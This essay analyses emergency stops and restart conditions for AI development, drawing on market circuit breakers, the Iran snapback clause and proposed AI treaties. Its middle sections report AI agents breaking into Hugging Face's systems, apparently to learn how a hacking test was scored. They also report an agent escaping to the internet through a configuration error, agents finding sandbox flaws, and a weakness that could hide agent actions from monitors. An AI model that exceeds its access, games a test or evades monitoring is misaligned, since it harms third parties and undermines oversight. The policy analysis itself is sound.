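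Not all the AI incidents of 2026 support the argument from speed. OpenAI took at least a month to notice that its agent had entered Australia's Medicare portal, and an automatic stop can only respond to what a company or government is monitoring. The argument is strongest for events that machines can detect immediately but people cannot respond to in time.

### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out which incidents call for an automatic stop. He considers only catastrophic cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If control cannot be regained, a response plan is useless, so he would focus beforehand on safeguards such as physical power-station switches that no software can bypass.

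He divides the remaining cases into two kinds. In an accidental loss of control, the harm comes from how systems interact. For example, trading or energy programs might compete for the same resources so quickly that they use them up before anyone can intervene. He expects this to end when something disconnects the systems from each other, so the right response is a circuit breaker that engineers install in advance and that acts automatically and resets quickly.

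In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally works against the people trying to contain it and adapts to what they do. Gruetzemacher wants people to make the decisions in this case. Officials would go through a planned series of increasingly severe measures, with more senior officials authorising each successive one, and would keep every measure in force until they had verified that it was safe to lift.

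Both kinds have three classes of severity:

| Class | What the incident justifies | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: authorised escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Measures within a single data centre at most | Automatic off switches, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating the system |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, dividing national networks | Cutting off networks and computing power |
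| 2 | Emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production |

Gruetzemacher's scheme lists some automatic stops for Class 2, but he would generally not use them there because a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe. He makes an exception for when people may already have lost the ability to order a shutdown.

He also proposes that officials use a measure only if the incident is doing roughly as much damage as the measure would. This fits the break-even calculation for binding rules, since a stop that does little damage can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. But the number of false alarms people can tolerate depends heavily on the scale of the stop. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and each has a one in a thousand chance of setting off a false alarm on a given day. The company can easily restart the roughly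 ten agents affected each day, but no country could tolerate ten network shutdowns a day.

The framework's strictest rule is that officials should not relax containment until they have removed the threat, because otherwise they return to where they started. After an accident, that may only require disabling the mechanism through which the systems interacted, then restarting them in a "safe mode" for checks. An adversarial system is harder to deal with because it may be able to start again once the restrictions end. The rule could also do serious harm, since a long shutdown of networks or power would disrupt food and medical supplies. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare those supplies in advance, partly so that leaders will dare to order a shutdown when they need one.

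The weak point is that somebody has to know which kind of incident it is. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and acknowledges that he doesn't explain how to tell the two kinds apart. In the invented hospital case, the engineer could not have known which it was at hour 3. But both responses begin by isolating the system, so an automatic stop could do that and leave people to choose between a quick reset and a long containment. Wrongly choosing the reset gives an adversarial system a second chance, while wrongly choosing containment after an accident prolongs the loss of service by several days.

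### The flash crash and the halts of March 2020

Gruetzemacher compares his circuit breakers with the systems that shut down nuclear reactors, disconnect power grids and halt share trading. Share markets are the best test of the three because traders know the rule and change their behaviour in response.

American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones share index fell 22.6 percent. The government task force that investigated the crash thought it far better to design halts in advance than to depend on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

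On 6 May 2010, worries about Europe's economy were already pushing share prices down when one firm began selling futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner of the futures regulator, puts the order at 75,000 contracts worth more than $4 billion. The firm's program was set to sell a fixed share of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs rapidly bought and resold the contracts, which raised the volume and made the firm's program sell faster. Share indices that were already down more than 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010).

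At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, although FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the firm's program kept selling until 2:51. No official could have assessed the situation in five seconds, so this is good evidence that a machine can usefully act first. But it is a single case, and buyers might have returned anyway.

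The pause also applied only to the futures. Some individual shares kept falling, a few of them to one cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The market-wide halt never took effect because its first level required a 10 percent fall in the Dow, which fell about 9 percent. That level also did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how often the exchanges have had to change the threshold for halting trading. In 1988 they set it at a fall of 250 points on the Dow, which was then 12 percent. By October 1997 they had raised it to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was a fall of only 4.5 percent. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading halted that month, and a second halt soon closed the market for the day. The exchanges then raised the first threshold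 to 10 percent, which proved too high in 2010, and lowered it to 7 percent in 2012. An AI rule with a fixed computing-power threshold would probably go out of date in the same way, as developers learn to do more with each unit of computing.

Under the current rule, a fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500, a broader index, stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. The 7 percent halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

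| Date | Trading stopped | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Working Group concludes that the halts calmed the market and did no harm. Its members came from the exchanges and their self-regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so they were partly judging their own system. They also couldn't know how those days would have gone without a halt. On all four days the index fell further after trading resumed, and the slide ended only on 23 March, when the Federal Reserve announced much larger support for the economy. The halts gave people time to think but didn't address the cause of the fall.

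Even this rule was partly manual. Staff at the futures exchange heard about each halt on a conference call and then stopped trading themselves, about a minute late. Roughly 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. A stop that covered several AI companies could easily have a similar delay if one of them was waiting for a phone call.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced its own market-wide rule at the start of 2016, based on the CSI 300, an index of the 300 largest companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges. A 5 percent move in the index normally stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day.

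Monday 4 January was the first trading day under the rule. The index fell 5 percent and trading stopped at 1:12 p.m., according to Shine's *Share trade halts after 7% plunge* (2016). Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes investors scrambling to sell before the index hit the second threshold and they no longer could. Seven minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7 percent, which closed the market.

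On Thursday 7 January, trading stopped at 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the market opened. DW reports that the index's fall reached 7 percent one minute after trading resumed. That evening the regulator suspended the rule, which had been in force for four trading days.

Traders fear being unable to trade during a halt, so they rush to trade before it, which makes the halt more likely. This is called the magnet effect. Suppose an investor who needs cash would lose 1 by selling at today's poor price, but would lose 4 if the market closed before he sold. He will sell as soon as he thinks the chance of a closure is above one quarter. His sale pushes the index closer to the threshold, which raises the chance of a closure for the next investor, who might otherwise have waited.

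China's regulator mentioned the magnet effect when it suspended the rule, but said the rule was not the main reason for the slump. Weak factory data, a falling currency and the coming end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders had also worried investors. Analysts told Fortune (2016) that the two triggers were too low and too close together. After the first halt, the Chinese market had to fall only another 2 percentage points to close for the day, whereas the American market has to fall another 13. The American exchanges had made a similar mistake in 1997.

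Researchers still disagree about whether halts help. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with a halt rule to the same market without one. As prices in the model approach the threshold that triggers a halt, they swing more violently and trading surges, which makes a halt more likely. The paper also finds support for this in real data. A halt harms investors when it stops them from sharing risks, but can help them when it interrupts irrational speculation.

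The American halts of 2020 look better in studies of actual trading. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that the halts increased purchases of the worst-hit shares and helped to stabilise the market. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group, found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. The Working Group also found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent, and noted that on 11 March the index fell 6.1 percent and then began to rise again. Nobody knows what would happen close to 20 percent, because the index has never come near that level under the current rule.

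*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. Other economists who studied intraday prices found no magnet effect between the two thresholds, so even this standard example is disputed.

A short pause seems fairly safe if the next, harsher step is a long way off. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes basing the halt on how violently prices are moving instead of how far they have fallen, which might reduce the remaining risk. An AI rule could similarly respond to a sudden change in what agents are doing instead of a fixed total, which would make it harder for a company or government to tell how close it was to triggering the rule.

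The magnet effect would be more dangerous between two armies than between traders, because each side would have a reason to seize what it could just before the stop. As with the 48-hour ban on retaliation, anything gained this way should not count in the settlement.

### The snapback clause

Diplomats have written a rule of this kind into a treaty-like agreement. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new resolution. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement, avoided this with a procedure known as snapback:

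1. A participant in the agreement notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. Any permanent member can veto that resolution.
4. If the Council does not adopt it, the old sanctions return after the thirtieth day without another vote.

A veto normally prevents the UN Security Council from acting, but under the snapback clause of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a veto would stop the Council from continuing sanctions relief. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran from renewed sanctions. In return, the clause was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and the agreement recorded Iran's statement that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments.

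The United States left the agreement in 2018 but tried to use the clause in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected. The United States announced that the sanctions were back in force, but almost every other government continued to treat them as lifted.

Britain, France and Germany were still participants when they invoked the clause on 28 August 2025. Iran had by then enriched uranium to 60 percent, far above the agreed limit of 3.67 percent, and had restricted inspections after the Israeli and American attacks in June. The three governments offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran gave inspectors access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but the two sides did not reach an agreement. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got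 only four votes, so it failed without a veto. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also got four votes. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on the night of 27 September.

Iran, Russia and China declared this invalid. They argued that the three European governments had broken their own commitments under the agreement and had not properly completed its dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had begun that procedure in January 2020. On 18 October, Iran, Russia and China announced that Resolution 2231 had expired, along with all its restrictions.

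The clause worked as designed, since no veto stopped the sanctions from returning, but it could not make Russia or China enforce them. The European Union and Britain restored their own sanctions, and Iran ended an inspection arrangement it had made in September. War began five months after the sanctions returned, but the conflict had so many other causes that it is impossible to say how much the clause contributed.

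The expiry date may also have hurried the Europeans. They had to act by mid-September or lose the power for good, and Russia was due to chair the Council in October. This was a kind of magnet effect, with a date as the threshold instead of a price. If the clause had lasted another year, they could have waited to see whether inspections resumed.

The snapback of sanctions on Iran was automatic only once a government had started it. That government decided for itself that Iran's breach was serious enough, and no neutral body had to confirm the decision. In 2020 and again in 2025, opponents challenged the accusers' right to start the process. An AI agreement would face the same challenge if one government could trigger a stop simply by declaring that the other had caused a serious incident. There would be less to dispute if both sides could check whether the trigger had been met.

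### Stops without a common operator

When the S&P 500 falls by 7 percent, the American exchanges halt trading under common rules and a single regulator, and traders who disagree must still stop trading there. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's essay acknowledges that a battlefield has no such central control. It proposes a treaty that would measure escalation by quantities such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the measure rose too fast, every AI weapon and advisory system on both sides would pause or scale back attacks, while surveillance continued.

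Each government would have to install the stop in its own weapons and believe that its enemy had done the same. An aggressor could also learn the threshold and stay below it. Suppose two states agree that their automated cyber operations will stop if either side breaks into more than 50 systems a day. An attacker could still break into the 49 most valuable systems each day. The essay suggests that the measure should also cover subtler forms of aggression, and that defenders should be able to respond in proportion. It accepts that the defending side might suffer short-term defeats in return for avoiding a wider war. But a government that was losing territory would probably switch the stop off.

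The opposite danger is that somebody triggers the stop deliberately. If 51 fake intrusions would shut down state B's automated defences, an attacker would have a reason to stage them. The stop should therefore halt attacks but leave defences running. It would also help if each state's systems stopped when they exceeded their own limits, so that A's agents would shut down if they entered foreign networks, whatever B's agents were doing. States could do this without a common operator. An attacker could still trigger such a stop with a planted password, but would then mostly be stopping software that had already gone where it should not.

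Governments could make a threshold harder to avoid by publishing what triggers the stop but keeping the exact number secret. The other side then couldn't check whether the stop had worked when it should, so it would have less to rely on. To help with this, two governments could let each other's engineers watch tests like those American exchanges run on their market-wide halts four times a year. Each test would show only that the stop worked that day, so the engineers would have to return regularly to check whether anyone had disconnected it.

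## Deciding when halted AI work may restart

Gruetzemacher's rule that officials should keep containment in place until they have removed the threat works only if someone can tell when the threat is gone. One observable event, such as an agent turning up on a foreign network, is enough to start a halt, but ending it requires showing that the same thing, or something worse, won't happen again, which no single event can do.

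Tests give only partial evidence that an agent is safe to restart. Suppose testers put a stray password in front of the agent from the invented hospital case 300 times, and it never uses one. An agent that misuses one password in a hundred would still pass that test about 5 percent of the time. If the company then ran 10,000 copies of that agent, and each came across one password a day, they would cause about 100 intrusions a day. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a real case in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none of them succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days.

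The technology also changes during a halt. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, a developer limited to a fixed amount of computing power could, after five years, build a system that would have needed 32 times as much at the start. Once training restarts, the model soon becomes more capable than the version that passed the tests.

Delaying a restart also harms the company, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose an accident would do 1,000 units of harm and each week of delay does the company 5 units. A first week of tests lowers the chance of an accident from 4 to 2 percent, a second to 1 percent and a third to half a percent. Those weeks prevent 20, 10 and 5 units of expected harm, so the tests should go on for two or three weeks. But if nine tenths of the harm from an accident would fall on outsiders, the first week saves the company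 only 2 units, and it would do better not to stop work at all.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the promise in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By the same logic, a company that halted while it was ahead could restart when a rival caught up, even if its safeguards were no better.

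OpenAI's rules have a similar exception. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk did not increase.

In mid-August 2026 Anthropic held that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, however, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It restarted part of that training, but it is unclear what it required before doing so or who made the decision.

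### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's August halt

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test of hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

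OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the halt that followed. OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models intended for release. That pause seems to have ended by the time the company announced it, so outsiders could not learn in advance what would end it.

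OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer because it first wanted smaller runs to provide "more evidence of alignment", meaning that its models behave as intended and respond to human oversight. It published this condition before restarting the run but did not specify how much evidence would be enough. Ten days later, OpenAI restarted the run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that new safety and security requirements were in place by then, and that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

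The same post gives some of the evidence. OpenAI tempted its models to attack the systems around a hacking test instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra, the new model, never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI did not say how many tests it ran, and the restarted run was for future versions of Astra, which could behave differently.

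The standard was changing during the halt. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its main security document. The version in force, the *Preparedness Framework*, required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of developing a model with "Critical" capabilities. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

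OpenAI had good reason to change its rules, because its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. Under the new system, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing as the work it monitors. But OpenAI wrote the new requirements, judged that it had met them, and was losing money while it decided. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

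### Eleven days in September

On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes an agent that reached a public chatbot service during a training task. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

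OpenAI's pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. The company disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these, tightened network restrictions and improved its shutdown systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it.

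This evidence is useful, but it does not rule out escape routes that take some effort to exploit, or that monitors would notice only after an agent had got out. The result may also soon be out of date. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company continuously attacks its own defences with its strongest models, but a model in training may become stronger than the ones that tested its enclosure.

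Confidence is also a poor condition for restarting work because nobody else can check it. In a separate pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but as of 22 October they had not verified the fixes. No outsider seems to have confirmed that the September condition was met.

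Anthropic took a different approach in November, when it delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that the delay would last at least six weeks so that the company could strengthen security and alignment. Anthropic said no safety incident had prompted the decision, according to InfoCom. A minimum term is easy to check and prevents a restart after one encouraging test, but six weeks may pass without any improvement in safety.

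| Halted work | Published condition for restarting | Who judged it met | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training of latest models, summer | None known before the pause ended | OpenAI | After two weeks |
| OpenAI: largest reinforcement learning run | More evidence of alignment | OpenAI | 28 August |
| OpenAI: most capable models, September | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI | 1 October |
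| Anthropic: some higher-risk training, summer | Unclear | Unclear | Partial |
| Anthropic: pretraining of next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic | None announced by 1 December |

### Safety cases

On 28 September, three days before it resumed training, OpenAI proposed a more demanding test. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, each would be a "safety case", an organised argument, backed by evidence, about how risky an activity is. The aviation and nuclear industries use safety cases, but OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

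卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure:

1. The training team explains how it will train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it.
2. Somebody from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team answers the dissent.
4. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
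5. If a new problem later undermines the case, a prepared plan pauses all the affected runs.

Letting any one reviewer veto a restart makes a large difference if the reviewers judge independently. Suppose three reviewers each have an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw. A single veto would stop 87.5 percent of flawed runs, while a majority vote would stop half. A veto also causes more needless delay. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one sound run in ten, a veto blocks 27 percent of sound runs and a majority vote about 3 percent. But reviewers who work for the same company and read the same documents will often miss the same flaw, so a reviewer from outside the company would probably add more than a fourth internal one.

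The fifth step matters most for an exit plan because it allows new evidence to reverse a restart. OpenAI was still introducing the procedure when it published the guidelines, and The Tribune's account of the October restart describes tests and repairs but no completed safety case. By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage of development, but it wrote only that its advisory group "may" review the results.

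### A shared measure

A company is more likely to accept a strict restart test if its rivals face the same one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that the company has to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first would concern how reliably people can monitor a model. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on what monitoring improvements each threshold would require.

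OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next piece of text a probability of 1/16 has a perplexity of 16, and lower is better. Developers split text into pieces differently, so their models' perplexities can't be compared directly. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, but one developer splits it into 100 pieces and the other into 200. If the first model's perplexity is 16, the second's is 4, because 16¹⁰⁰ equals 4²⁰⁰.

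Developers could correct for this difference, but according to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold. OpenAI's published figures also come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

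### How treaties end

Governments that jointly limited AI would also have to decide when to ease the limits. In a paper for a July 2026 workshop, Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, examined how a treaty imposing such limits should end. He assumes that NATO's members and China cap the computing power used to train an AI model and later raise the cap in steps. He calls a requirement for raising the cap a "relaxation condition".

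Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them includes criteria for success that, once met, would end the whole treaty. They mostly regulate what happens when one state wants to leave.

The ban on biological weapons has no end point because nobody expects such weapons to become safe, whereas most proposed limits on AI are meant to be temporary. A closer precedent, which Finke does not discuss, is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Some restrictions were to end after eight years, or sooner if international inspectors concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The inspectors never reached that conclusion, so the UN's missile restrictions expired on the scheduled date in October 2023.

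The withdrawal clauses vary widely. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, required two years' notice but no reason. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice and an explanation of the "extraordinary events" behind the decision. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many members still don't recognise its departure. Under the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, a state that is at war when its notice expires stays bound until the war ends. An AI treaty could usefully copy this rule, because governments will be most tempted to leave during a confrontation.

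If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, international law generally lets a member leave only if all the members consent, or if the treaty's nature or the parties' intentions imply a right to leave. A member may also rely on a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one the parties did not foresee. Finke finds such changes hard to predict, but gives one likely example, in which a country outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of overtaking its members. Negotiators who had read his paper could hardly claim not to have foreseen this, so they would do better to cover it in the treaty.

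### Four tests for a relaxation condition

Finke judges each possible condition by four tests. A condition is accurate if it reflects the real level of risk, even when companies try to meet it without becoming safer or opponents of AI try to keep the limits in place. It is verifiable if everyone can tell that it holds and trust the evidence. It respects sovereignty if a government that changes its mind still has a plausible way out. It has precedent if earlier treaties have successfully used something similar.

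| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
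| A later agreement on conditions | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

The ratings are Finke's own judgements, and some are debatable. For example, he rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his text but medium in his table.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and the result depends heavily on that order. If "low" counts as 1, "medium" as 2 and "high" as 3, and the four tests have equal weight, the fixed time limit scores highest, with 9 points. If the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order, progress in preparedness scores highest, with 23 points, ahead of the absence of incidents with 21 and the fixed limit with 19. Governments that trust each other less, and therefore care more about verifiability, might reasonably choose the fixed limit.

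Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It resembles the abilities that capability-based planning tries to build. A council of experts could judge preparedness, but governments may not want it to decide how much risk they accept. The council could instead judge narrower achievements, such as a mathematical proof that a system cannot produce certain harmful output, or a full account of the concepts a model uses to reach its answers. Finke does not think any one of these would be enough.

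An absence of incidents is weak evidence that work can safely restart, though it looks easier to check. Systems that cause no incidents for a year under limits might still cause them once the limits are lifted. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident deliberately.

### Five years to agree on the conditions

Finke recommends that the treaty last five years, with the limits in force from the start. During that time, a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing the limits, which the members would have to accept. The conditions would cover uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members could not agree after five years, they could extend the treaty for two more years or let it end. A member could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

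Finke's model is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, whose members did not yet know what measures they needed and promised to study the question first. The convention imposed no binding cuts, and Finke considers that approach too slow for AI. He would impose limits from the start and postpone the decision about ending them, so that the organisation can first see how they affect safety research.

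The treaty is weakest when its members disagree. Under Finke's terms, an extension seems to require agreement, so a government that wants the limits gone can reject every draft condition, refuse to extend, and wait for the treaty to end. The snapback clause worked similarly, since a refusal to act was enough to bring the sanctions back. Companies that expected the treaty to end could also stockpile chips during the fifth year. The treaty could instead continue until its members agree to end it, but then the most cautious government could keep the limits forever, and fewer governments would sign. Finke suggests that the consent of some members might be enough, which would help with both problems if the most powerful members accepted it.

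### Where the four months come from

Finke's most precise recommendation is a notice period of about four months, meant to free members from the treaty's limit on training runs in time to stay ahead of a country outside it. He imagines that this country, previously far behind, has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. He assumes a limit of roughly what a single American data centre contributes to one of today's largest training runs. The fastest planned construction time for a data centre of that class, which uses a gigawatt of power, is 12 months, but developers have completed one facility for advanced AI in about four, and he uses the shorter time. Most of the notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements are longer.

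If construction takes *b* months, the members take *d* months to notice it, and the notice period is *n* months, they are free before the rival's data centre is ready only if

*d* + *n* ≤ *b*.

If construction takes four months (*b* = 4) and the notice period is also four months (*n* = 4), this works only if the members detect the construction on the first day. If they take a month to detect it, the notice period must be no longer than three months. If construction takes only two months and the notice period stays at four, the rival can start training at least two months before the members are free to. That may not matter much, because the members would already have data centres and could prepare to use them during the notice period.

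Finke partly recognises that a lower limit causes a bigger problem, noting that a smaller data centre would be quicker to build. Suppose the treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. About 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at 40 percent of their top speed, could do that many in a month. They would need only a megawatt or two of power and might fit into an existing building, so *b* could be a few weeks. No practical notice period would then be short enough, and the members would have to rely on keeping track of chips.

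A notice period shorter than four months would give the other members less warning when a partner leaves in order to race ahead, and they would want as much warning as possible. The treaty could require long notice in general and shorter notice when inspectors confirm that an outsider is building. If no outsider could realistically compete, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether.

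### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed the limit of 10²⁴ calculations in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes AI far more capable than humans is likely to cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt until developers could build such systems safely, which might take decades. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, which developers could otherwise use to make models more capable without more computing.

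Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Finke similarly estimates that American models are about seven months ahead. OpenAI's pauses of 14 and 11 days were short by comparison, although its American competitors may be much closer behind.

Finke quotes three of the draft's conditions for ending the halt: an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a globally monitored development project that proceeds "with due caution". These are closer to criteria for success than anything in the treaties he surveyed, but they are hard to verify. The third also creates an odd incentive, because any country the project could not go ahead without could keep the halt in force by refusing to join.

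If nobody can agree on whether AI has become safe, Finke's treaty ends after five or seven years, perhaps too early, while the halt that Scher and colleagues propose continues, perhaps long after it has stopped being useful. Whether it is worse to restart too early or too late depends mainly on how likely catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and on that view an unnecessary decade of delay is a much smaller mistake than restarting too early.

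Governments could make "consensus" more precise by deciding in advance who votes. If Washington and Beijing each appointed ten experts and required 16 votes to end the halt, at least six experts from each country would have to agree. Either government could therefore prolong the halt by telling five of its experts to vote no, and the country behind in AI would have the stronger reason to do so.

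## When more than two parties must agree

If a plan needs the consent of the United States, China, Russia, the European Union and the company that owns the model, any of the five can block it.

Suppose each party independently accepts a proposed term with probability 0.8. Two parties both accept with probability 0.8² = 0.64, while five all accept with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. A term that two parties would probably agree on would therefore probably fail among five.

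Governments tend to accept or refuse together, rather than independently, because they read the same news and pressure one another. Suppose that in 70 percent of crises the mood is calm and each party accepts with probability 0.95, while in the other 30 percent each accepts with probability 0.45. Each party's average probability of accepting is still 0.8, but all five now accept in about 55 percent of crises. If four of them always followed the fifth, all five would accept in 80 percent.

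Conflicting interests lower the chance that all five parties agree. If every version of the term hurts somebody, and each party refuses in a different fifth of cases, then somebody always refuses. Knowing only that each party has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, we can conclude only that the chance of all five agreeing is between 0 and 80 percent.

A government can make agreement more likely by offering the most reluctant party a side deal, such as a trade concession. But once the other parties see that the last to agree gets a side deal, each has a reason to delay agreeing.

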